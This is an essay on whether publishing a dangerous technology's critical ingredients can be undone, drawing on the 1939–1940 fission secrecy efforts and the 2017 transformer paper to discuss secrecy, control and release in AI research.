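# Can the publication of a dangerous technology's ingredients be reversed? Secrecy, release and AI research

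## What is the argument that publication cannot be undone?

Scientists publish their results so that other people can check them and build on them. Most results stay harmless, but occasionally a dangerous technology turns out to depend on one that has been in print for years, and by then copies of it are in libraries and on computers all over the world. The best-known case is the set of papers on splitting uranium that appeared in open journals in 1939. A later case is the genome of the smallpox virus, the complete sequence of its genetic instructions. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out in an essay on biological risk that when researchers put the genome online, nobody could yet build an organism from a sequence. Machines that write DNA to order then became cheap, which made the published genome far more useful to someone who wanted the virus.

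A critical ingredient is a result, method or artefact without which a dangerous technology would come much later or cost much more. The usual view is that nobody can take such an ingredient back once it is published. Whether that is true matters a good deal in AI research, where people publish papers, working code, datasets and sometimes finished models.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may do harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". False information does harm too, but a correction can help against it, whereas a working blueprint has no error to correct. The definition is very wide. Bostrom's catalogue includes blackmail and film spoilers as well as bombs, and it does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.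 A result can therefore be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing.

### The premises

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Copying information costs almost nothing, so a published result soon exists in more places than anyone can trace.
2. The importance of a result often shows only years after its publication.
3. Nobody can make people forget what they have learned.
4. So a mistaken publication is permanent and a mistaken delay is not, since whoever held a result back can still publish it tomorrow.

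People use the argument that publication cannot be undone to urge waiting when there is doubt about whether to publish. Once the information is public, they often use the same argument to justify giving up on restraint, which they now consider pointless.

The second moral goes too far even if every premise is true, because a result that is already public can become more widely known. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk of pointing to the good ones, including those already in print. In 2018, a team published its assembly of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought from a commercial supplier. Specialists learned little from this about what was feasible, because other groups had already assembled far larger genomes. But Esvelt (2018) observed in *Inoculating science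 against potential pandemics and information hazards* that news coverage explained the principle and its possibilities to everybody else. Esvelt then mentioned other hazards that were already public and deliberately gave no citations for them.

The premises about copying and forgetting are old. In an 1813 letter to Isaac McPherson about patents, Thomas Jefferson wrote that a person can keep an idea to himself only by not telling anyone. Once he shares it, everyone has it, and the receiver "cannot dispossess himself of it". Jefferson added that the giver loses nothing, just as a candle does not dim when someone lights another from it. These claims are true of a single idea and a single mind, and computers have made copying even easier.

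These claims are weaker when applied to a technology, which needs more than ideas. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), biologists seldom write down the know-how of laboratory work, and the lack of it may be an important barrier to misuse. People acquire this know-how, called tacit knowledge, through practice and personal contact. Passing it on takes effort, and it can die out if its holders retire without training successors. Only historical evidence can show whether published knowledge has ever become inaccessible again, either in this way or through government suppression.

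The importance of a piece of research sometimes becomes clear only later, as it did with smallpox and with the transformer, the network design behind today's leading AI models, which began as a method for machine translation. It is still unclear how often this happens and whether a careful person could have predicted it. Lewis and colleagues think that nobody could have predicted the hazard in many instances, but that somebody could have in others. They also point out that many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and that any one piece is less dangerous the more of the others are missing. A paper can therefore become more dangerous after publication, because other people find the missing pieces or because some technique becomes cheaper. To judge the risk at the time of publication, an author would have to forecast other people's work for a decade or more.

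The argument is most open to dispute where it contrasts permanent publication with temporary delay. Information withheld today can be published tomorrow, but not everything that happens in the meantime can be undone. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances there are, which existing antitoxins apparently failed to neutralise. Because no antidote existed, they left out the gene sequence, with the journal's agreement. Lewis and colleagues recount that this sharply cut the number of groups that could work on an antidote. When other laboratories did obtain the organism, their reassessment, published in 2016, contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Secrecy had made it harder to find out that the alarm was largely false.

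One can read this case either way. The delay did end, which fits the argument that delays can be reversed, and nobody seems to have died because of it. But if the toxin had been as bad as reported and somebody had used it in those years, the lost time would have been as irrecoverable as a leaked file. Bostrom, who takes the dangers of knowledge seriously, accepts that ignorance is dangerous too, and often more so. The asymmetry is therefore a reason to lean towards waiting when publication could do very great harm and waiting would do little, but it does not show that waiting does little harm.

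The argument also depends on two usually unstated assumptions. The first is that readers can build the technology from what they have read. If they lack the materials, money or skill, the publication is permanent but the danger may never arise. The second is that the information would otherwise have stayed secret. If a second group would have found and published the same result eight months later, the first group's mistake brought the danger forward by eight months, which may be serious but isn't permanent. The value of a delay therefore depends on how often, and how quickly, others make the same discovery independently.

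### How an AI model is made

Nearly all of today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. The weights are useless at first, but training adjusts them until the model can translate a letter or write a program.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model. They choose an algorithm, which here means the network's layout and the procedure for adjusting it. They gather and clean data, mostly text and images from across the internet. Then they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and whenever it gets something wrong, the procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of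 thousands of specialised chips, whose computing power is usually called compute. Further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material fits the model for its intended uses. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model and train it further to change how it behaves. Some developers let the public download the file, which makes the model open-weight. Others offer a hosted model, keeping the file on their own or a partner's computers and letting people use the model over a network.

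Jefferson's point about candles applies to algorithms, data and weights, which are all information, but not to compute, which is machinery and can't be sent electronically.

### What there is to publish

"Publishing the technology" can mean anything from revealing that it works to releasing the finished product. These forms of publication leave the reader with very different amounts of work, and the table lists them roughly from the most work to the least.

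| What comes out | Example | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that something is possible | News that an atomic bomb has exploded | Nearly everything, though no longer the courage to bet on an unproven project |
| An idea | Using nuclear fission as an explosive | Measurements, a design, materials, skill |
| A measured value | The number of neutrons a splitting uranium atom gives off | A design, materials and skill; the reader can now calculate whether the idea is worth pursuing |
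| A full recipe | A weapon blueprint, or a paper with every step of a training method | Materials or compute, and whatever skill the recipe leaves out |
| Code | The program that trains an AI model | Data, compute, some engineering |
| Data | A virus genome, or a cleaned training set | For the virus, laboratory skill and DNA; for the model, an algorithm and compute |
| Trained weights | The file of an open-weight model | Computers to run it on, far fewer than training took |

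The order is not strict and depends largely on the reader. A good dataset may save some readers more work than the code would, and others less. Bostrom separates the hazard of specific data, such as a pathogen's genome, from the hazard of a general idea, and notes that the idea alone may be enough for a well-prepared developer. But Lewis and colleagues remark that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is of practical use only to something like a state, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Published weights are closer to the software flaw, because the expensive work of training the model is already done.

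Someone who downloads a model's weights can use and alter that model, but the weights do not include instructions for making a better one. A company or government with plenty of compute may gain more from a short paper describing a new training method than from a competitor's weights. A policy to keep existing models away from criminals would therefore withhold weights, while a policy to slow down a rival laboratory might focus more on withholding training methods.

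Hosting a model without releasing its weights does not fully contain its abilities either. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one, without needing the stronger model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who got highly capable models by further training on as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot by itself push beyond the best existing models, but it does spread their abilities.

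### Secrecy and control

Reversing a publication could mean making the information unavailable again to those who could misuse it (restoring secrecy), or preventing the dangerous use while the information stays public (restoring control).

Patents show the difference between keeping an invention secret and controlling its use. A patent office publishes the details of an invention for anyone to read, but for a term of years the owner can still go to court to stop a rival from manufacturing it. Jefferson wrote in the same letter that a listener cannot give an idea back and that society may, if it chooses, grant someone the exclusive right to profit from it.

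The genomes of viruses that might kill millions are online. Esvelt proposed screening orders for DNA rather than removing the genomes. Most laboratories that can assemble a virus from short pieces of DNA have to order the pieces, and suppliers can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. In 2018 this screening was voluntary and did not cover about a fifth of the market. Esvelt wanted it to be universal and estimated that governments could halve the price of screened DNA for about $500 million a year, when the United States alone was spending about $7 billion a year on biodefence. Esvelt warns in the same article that a single well-meaning scientist can release a hazard "irretrievably". This is consistent with the proposal, because screening can still limit who obtains the DNA after secrecy is permanently lost.

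This kind of control has to be maintained, however, and new technology can end it. A benchtop machine that makes DNA would let its owner bypass the supplier. Esvelt therefore asked for compulsory locks in the hardware, and expected misuse to be hard to control if the machines arrived before the screening system.

In AI, the closest equivalent to the DNA order is the chip. Someone who has read about a training method still needs compute to use it, and a government can try to restrict access to that compute. Someone who has downloaded the weights needs much less compute, because the developer has already done the training. They can also run the model where no one is monitoring it.

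## What happened when physicists tried to withhold fission research?

In 1939 and 1940, before anyone had built a reactor or a bomb, physicists tried to keep some of their uranium results out of print. They failed to keep back the first important result but withheld several later ones, so one can compare what publication revealed with what secrecy protected.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that a uranium nucleus can split in two when hit by a neutron, one of the uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei. This process, called fission, releases millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction. If each fission also releases more than one neutron, and enough of these hit other uranium nuclei, the reaction sustains itself. Nuclear reactors and atomic bombs both depend on such a chain reaction, but at the start of 1939 nobody knew whether fission released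 any neutrons.

### Szilard's plan

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for England, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Weart (1976) used private papers and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's response in *Scientists with a secret*. In 1935 Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He expected little support, writing that many people would think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

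British physicists found secrecy alien to science, suspected that Szilard wanted money from the patent on his idea, and thought his chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the chain reaction. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed, and that he wanted to start his search some distance from uranium in the periodic table. By December 1938 Szilard had given up too. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled writing to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent shortly before he heard about fission.

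By then Szilard was in New York, where the leading nuclear physicist was Enrico Fermi of Columbia University, a refugee from Fascist Italy. Szilard sent word to Fermi that fission work should stay secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, went to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that he would not call a 10 per cent chance of dying from pneumonia remote. Szilard later thought that they had both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

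On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whom he considered the most likely person besides Fermi to look for neutrons released by fission. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", but made no definite request. He said only that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication, and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission research without mentioning secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's group assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea and, as his collaborator Lew Kowarski recalled, "simply published".

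### The French refusal

The French note, published in *Nature* in March 1939, reported that fission does release neutrons. Szilard's team and Fermi's team, both at Columbia, had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority and arranged for the journal to delay publication.

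Then the Columbia physicists heard about the French note. Fermi concluded that they no longer had a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the French had not yet reported how many neutrons each fission gives off, and a chain reaction depends on that number. He also expected Joliot to agree eventually to withhold results, since the Americans would be reading French results while the French saw none of theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

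While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends tried to get other laboratories to agree. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban with a fuller version of the 1935 plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists and a team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised their support. Szilard's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting America, went along with the plan, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and thought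 it hard if not impossible to keep important results from military experts.

Joliot's group discussed the cable at length. According to Weart, its members later recalled expecting industrial reactors long before bombs, and fearing that they would lose the money to develop reactors if somebody else published first. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The pact had no precedent and seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, so the French did not believe everyone would keep to it. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already understood why chain reactions mattered.

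Joliot gave fewer reasons when he wrote to Szilard on 19 April. He accepted the principle of an agreement but thought it had to cover every laboratory able to work on the question, and he noted that journals and newspapers were already explaining how much energy fission might release. He called these his only reasons. He did not mention money or priority in the letter, perhaps because they mattered little or were awkward to admit.

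Joliot's group first replied, around 5 April, that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had reported in February that the Carnegie team had seen neutrons. This was a misunderstanding, since the Carnegie neutrons came from radioactive fragments some seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable, and Joliot answered that he favored publishing.

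Pegram's decision that Columbia should publish everything also rested on a mistake. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew about the Columbia results and took this as proof that they had already spread. But Szilard himself had told the physicist, in confidence.

So people in both cities gave up on secrecy partly because they overestimated how much had already got out. Fermi and the French also overestimated their competition. They assumed that physicists everywhere were looking for these neutrons, but Weart found that only their two laboratories were doing such experiments. Better information might well have changed Pegram's mind, though perhaps not Joliot's, since he stuck to his decision after Szilard had corrected him.

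The French sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, and the journal printed it on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart argues that it prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and begin experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office.

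In *Piles of piles*, Reed (2020) dates the letter to the War Office to 24 April, two days after the French paper, but traces Joos's letter to a colloquium on fission at his own university. By 29 April German officials had held a conference and recommended a ban on uranium exports. The timing fits Weart's account, though the programmes might have started a few months later without the number in the French paper. But the German programme never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. British scientists did more than anyone to convince American administrators in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, as Wellerstein told Grace. The paper that Szilard had tried to stop may have helped his own side more than Germany, but nobody could have known that in April 1939.

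### The second attempt

Szilard regretted the failure but had not given up hope. In July 1939 he wrote to Joliot that "the really dangerous questions have so far not been raised", and that physicists might still set up a second line of defence.

Those questions concerned how to get a chain reaction going in practice. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits readily when a slow neutron hits it. Separating the two is extremely difficult because they are chemically identical. The alternative is to spread lumps of uranium through a moderator, a material that slows neutrons but absorbs few of them. The practical candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which makes up only a tiny fraction of ordinary water.

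The table follows Weart's list of published and unpublished discoveries, with the neptunium paper added from the same article.

| Result | Publication | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Each fission gives off two or three neutrons (Columbia and Paris) | In print, spring 1939 | A chain reaction became a serious prospect |
| Uranium-235 is the kind that splits (Bohr and Wheeler) | In print, 1939 | Bomb-makers knew what they would have to separate |
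| A reactor of uranium and graphite should work (Szilard) | Held back, February 1940 | The calculations would have encouraged other laboratories to build one |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons (Anderson and Fermi) | Held back, spring 1940 | Graphite could replace scarce heavy water |
| A reactor would make a new element, later named plutonium, that should split like uranium-235 (Turner) | Held back, May 1940 | It opened a route to a bomb without separating uranium |
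| Neutrons turn some uranium into neptunium (McMillan and Abelson) | In print, June 1940 | Neptunium is the first step towards plutonium |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be separated (Frisch and Peierls) | Held back, spring 1940 | A bomb needed kilograms of material and not tons |

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans and Russians carried on. Szilard sent his reactor paper to the *Physical Review* in February 1940 and asked the editor to delay printing it. Weart presents this as restraint. In his own account in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard adds that he was also using the paper as a threat, since he proposed to publish unless the American government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. The government moved slowly. At a meeting of its uranium committee that April, an admiral suggested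 that the physicists censor themselves as they felt necessary.

That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had let the Columbia papers be published a year earlier, now asked Fermi not to publish this result, and Fermi withheld it.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard his paper that pointed the way to plutonium. Szilard replied that his own reactor paper was secret, implying that an official policy was coming, and persuaded Turner to delay publication. A few weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a paper on neptunium by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had been studying elements heavier than uranium and had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Until then, secrecy had depended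 on authors recognising that their results were dangerous or on Szilard reaching them in time, and neither happened with McMillan and Abelson.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a better arrangement to the National Research Council, a body of American scientists, in which a committee would review papers before publication. Smyth's official American account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a subcommittee of physicists and chemists working on uranium and then told the editors whether to print them. The subcommittee passed harmless papers and sent sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. Authors no longer had to know why a result was dangerous, as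 long as an editor was suspicious enough to consult Breit.

The scheme had no legal force. It worked partly because France was collapsing as Breit wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that six months earlier "I should have been opposed to any such procedure". Breit also promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, so that they would not lose credit. Szilard had also worried about lost credit and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications before they had made a name for themselves.

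Smyth judged the committee very successful. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how the promise to authors turned out. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues submitted their papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941, and the *Physical Review* printed them in April 1946. By then, the editor thought Smyth's account already contained everything in the letters he was releasing. Despite the delay, the two best-known authors, Seaborg and McMillan, still received credit and shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

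### What others found for themselves

Several of these secrets had more than one discoverer. Weart lists physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union who worked out between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator. They already had the basic idea, so Szilard's paper would have given them only more detailed calculations and the encouragement of a second opinion.

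The physicist Fritz Houtermans, working in wartime Germany, had not seen Turner's paper when he thought of making plutonium in a reactor. According to *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024), he built on work by two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton. He did not tell his friend Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German programme, what was in his report, and no competent physicist read it until 1944. Turner's article would have been much harder to overlook in the *Physical Review*, so withholding it probably had some value, even though others could arrive at the same idea.

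Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb in a secret memorandum for the British government. But Peierls had earlier published the mathematical method, after wondering whether he should. The historian David Holloway explained in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet physicists Zeldovich and Khariton used the published method to reach their own figure of 10 kilograms. The German invasion in June 1941 interrupted their work before they could publish the result.

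### Did the withheld carbon value mislead Germany?

Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. They could have corrected this mistake with Fermi's result. Reed likewise attributes the German choice of heavy water to an experimental error that Walther Bothe made in January 1941.

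Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports, recalculated the experiments and rejected most of this story. Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen had placed a neutron source in a sphere of graphite bricks from the firm Siemens and measured how far the neutrons spread. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus absorbs a neutron as an area, here in millibarns, and Bothe could calculate it from

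σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where σₐ is the area for absorption, σₛ the area for scattering (deflecting a neutron without absorbing it), N the number of atoms in a given volume, and L the diffusion length, which measures how far neutrons travel before absorption. Bothe found an L of 36 centimetres, which gave 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. To separate the carbon from its impurities he burned a sample, measured how strongly the ash absorbed neutrons, and subtracted the result. This left 7.5 millibarns for carbon, give or take 1. Another member of the German programme had calculated that a reactor could work only below 7.8, and Bothe concluded that even the best technical carbon would hardly do.

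Bothe had made two errors. First, he took the scattering cross-section, σₛ, to be 4 barns, whereas a modern simulation gives 4.93, so his absorption figures were about a fifth too high. Fermi used nearly the same wrong value. Second, when Bothe burned a graphite sample to test its ash for boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly even in traces, some of the boron escaped. He therefore attributed its absorption to the carbon. Fermi had done the same test about two weeks earlier and was just as puzzled to find so little boron.

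The Germans soon suspected what had gone wrong. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in the Siemens graphite. When the German Army reviewed the uranium work in February 1942, its experts acknowledged that carbon probably absorbed fewer neutrons than Bothe had measured. They still rejected graphite because they considered a purer kind practically impossible to make.

Park and colleagues think this decision was reasonable. By their corrected figures, the Siemens graphite absorbed 7.7 millibarns, compared with about 3.2 for pure carbon and 4.1 for the best graphite in the first working reactor, which Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. American manufacturers had reached that purity with an exceptionally clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, furnaces at about 3,000°C, and a wartime priority that put the project ahead of every other customer. Germany had received no American petroleum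 coke since January 1940 and was short of coke for making steel. German calculations also showed that heavy water multiplied neutrons ten times better than carbon for the same mass of uranium.

Fermi's secret number was also less valuable than it seemed. His 1940 value of 3.0 millibarns is close to the modern one for pure carbon, but he had measured impure commercial graphite, and Park and colleagues think he got this value through a flaw in his method. A repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Heisenberg had already predicted 3.0 from theory. A German table of neutron data even listed 3 millibarns in 1942, wrongly credited to Bothe, and German physicists did not return to graphite. This is weak evidence that the secret mattered little, because they had largely settled on heavy water by then and a line in a table is less persuasive than an experiment.

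A weaker form of Weart's suggestion is still plausible. If Fermi's value had appeared in the spring of 1940, Bothe would have had it some nine months before his own experiment. A measured value that agreed with Heisenberg's prediction might have led him to suspect impurities at once and to look for better graphite while the Army was still interested. But he would still have lacked suitable coke, and nobody had a method for removing the boron with chlorine until 1947. Withholding Fermi's value may have delayed the Germans somewhat, but the lack of pure enough graphite was probably the greater obstacle.

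Weart's claim that Soviet scientists at first did not seriously consider carbon is also open to question. *An Early History of Heavy Water* says that Zeldovich and Khariton reviewed Joliot's and Fermi's results in October 1939 and concluded that heavy water and carbon were the only feasible moderators. In 1940, Khariton nevertheless based his calculations for a reactor on 15 tonnes of heavy water.

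### Silence as a signal

When scientists stop publishing on a promising subject, outsiders may guess why. In April 1940 Szilard wrote to Joliot that Germany was reportedly preventing publications on uranium and continuing the work in secret, and gave this as a reason to reconsider delaying their own papers. Two years later a Soviet physicist inferred something similar about the Americans and the British.

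Georgy Flyorov had helped to discover that uranium occasionally splits without a neutron striking it. In the standard account, which *An Early History of Heavy Water* repeats, he was serving with the air force near Voronezh when he searched a university library for foreign reactions to this discovery and found that the foreign fission researchers he knew of had stopped publishing. He then wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, drew attention to this letter, which a Moscow newspaper had recently published in full. Flyorov had noticed that recent American, British and German physics journals contained nothing on fission, concluded that scientists there were secretly working on something, and urged Stalin to act.

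The inference is well documented, and it was correct about America and Britain. Its effect is much less certain. *An Early History of Heavy Water* gives the impression that the letter led directly to a Soviet programme. Igor Golovin, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, said only that the letter may have played some role.

Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow through spies in October 1941, about six months before Flyorov's letter. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was advancing on the city and the head of Soviet intelligence suspected a trick. More intelligence followed, this time about German work, and Stalin ordered a project on 28 September 1942. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also credit secret reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest. Flyorov's letter may have helped, but there is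 little reason to think it was decisive.

Soviet physicists had also thought of a bomb without the silence to prompt them. Maslov (1941), in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, asked the defence commissar that February for military work on uranium and based the case on recent papers, "most of them published abroad".

Flyorov could infer something from the silence because he knew who worked on fission and was expecting a response from them. Censorship caused only part of that silence. Smyth records that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, and that the number of papers reaching Breit's committee fell almost to nothing. Even by passing every harmless paper it received, the committee could not have hidden that physicists had stopped writing them.

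## Can anyone tell beforehand which results will prove critical?

Most of the physicists who held back uranium papers in 1940 feared one particular weapon and could ask of each new result whether it brought that weapon closer. The neptunium paper was published because its authors were thinking about something else. Most researchers are in the same position, since the dangerous use of their work, if there ever is one, doesn't exist yet.

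The transformer, which underlies today's leading AI models, is a good test of how much anyone can foresee beforehand. The paper, publicity and peer reviews from 2017 are all public, so readers can check what people wrote before they knew what the transformer would lead to.

### A better way to translate

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set out to improve machine translation. The leading translation programs were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The summary after the tenth word depends on the summary after the ninth, so the computer cannot begin one step until it has finished the last. This wastes the capacity of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Recurrent networks also have difficulty connecting distant words, because the information has to survive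 every step in between.

Uszkoreit (2017), a co-author of the paper, gave the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog. A recurrent network must process the words between "bank" and "river" before it can identify the kind of bank. A transformer compares the two words directly, using a method called attention.

For every word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query by the key of each word in the sentence, which gives a score for how relevant that word is. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and replaces the original word's representation with the weighted average of all the values. For a whole sentence at once, the formula is

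Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the words, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by √dₖ stops the scores from growing too large, and softmax is the function that turns them into weights.

Nearly all of this is multiplication of large tables, which GPUs do very fast, and the words can be processed at the same time. A recurrent layer needs 50 consecutive steps to process 50 words, while an attention layer needs the same small number of steps for a sentence of any length. However, the attention layer compares every word with every word in the sentence, which makes 2,500 comparisons for those 50 words. A transformer still writes its translation one word at a time, but during training it is given the correct translation and can process all the positions together.

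Researchers were already adding attention to recurrent networks when Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part. Their larger model scored 28.4 on an English-to-German translation test using BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's output matches human translations. The previous best system, a combination of several networks, had scored 26.36 and needed more than three times as much computation to train. The new model trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

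*Attention Is All You Need* made modest claims. It reported that the design also did well at parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar, and described plans to try it on images, audio and video. One author may have hoped for more. In USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT*, that author recalls seeking "a universal model" that would combine every kind of input, as the brain does. But that recollection dates from after ChatGPT, and the paper's conclusion doesn't go that far.

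### What a reviewer could have known

NIPS, the conference that accepted *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017, published the paper's three peer reviews. The first reviewer called it a clear accept and expected it to have a "significant impact" on language processing "almost instantly", although none of its techniques seemed strikingly novel in themselves. The second praised the shorter training time and put the gain in translation quality at about one BLEU point. None of the three mentioned misuse or any application beyond language.

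The reviewers mostly complained that the paper disclosed too little. The first had spent a lot of time rebuilding the system, had to search the authors' code for settings, and suggested printing them in the paper. The second wanted formal definitions, and the third hoped for "a more in depth version".

By then it was also too late to withhold anything. The paper had been online since June, and the first reviewer called it "already the talk of the community" and said many people were trying to reproduce the results. At the end of August Uszkoreit told readers that they could download Google's code and train their own transformer with a few commands. Breit's committee of 1940 could intervene because physicists sent their papers to a journal first, whereas machine learning conferences review papers that interested researchers have already read.

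An attentive reviewer could still have gone further than these three did. The paper's tests showed that bigger versions worked better, the design clearly suited the available chips, and the parsing result suggested that it was not limited to translation. The reviewer could have predicted wide importance from this evidence, but to predict danger, they would also have had to guess that a network trained only to continue text would learn to answer questions and write programs, and that companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

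Some people already had part of that missing piece. OpenAI had trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit in it that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of a conversation with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sutskever recalls that his colleagues took this as a sign that prediction could teach a network what a text means. He says they also believed strongly that bigger networks would be better, and that they saw the transformer's value as soon as it came out. They used it to train GPT-1, the first of the models that led to ChatGPT. People often overestimate their past foresight, but GPT-1 did appear about a year after the transformer paper.

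The wider field also recognized the transformer's importance quickly. In March 2019 *Transformer Networks for State of the Art Natural Language Processing* (2019), a blog post for students, called it perhaps the most groundbreaking deep-learning result of 2017. A month earlier, OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, a transformer, for fear of misuse. The technical importance was therefore visible within months, and a possible danger within two years. Reviewers screening for important work would have caught the transformer paper, but reviewers screening for dangerous work probably would have missed it unless they happened to know what OpenAI was trying to do.

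Whether the transformer was a critical ingredient depends on what people would have done without it. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", compared recurrent networks to the steam engine at an event that NVIDIA reported on. He said people could have had an industrial revolution on steam, but "it would just have been a pain". By that account, the technology was possible without the transformer but much more expensive. The transformer would still meet the definition of a critical ingredient if the saving was large enough.

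### Gains that grow with scale

An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this gain and identify which inventions it had come from.

The compute-equivalent gain measures how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If the old method needs an amount of compute C to reach some level of performance, and the new method needs C / f(C), the gain is f(C). A small experiment is enough to reveal the gain if f is the same for every C, but if f grows with C, a small experiment makes the invention look less valuable than it is at larger scales.

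In the first set of experiments, the researchers swapped the components of a small modern transformer for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from a recurrent network, saved a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for untested factors, such as better data, the estimated total saving at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

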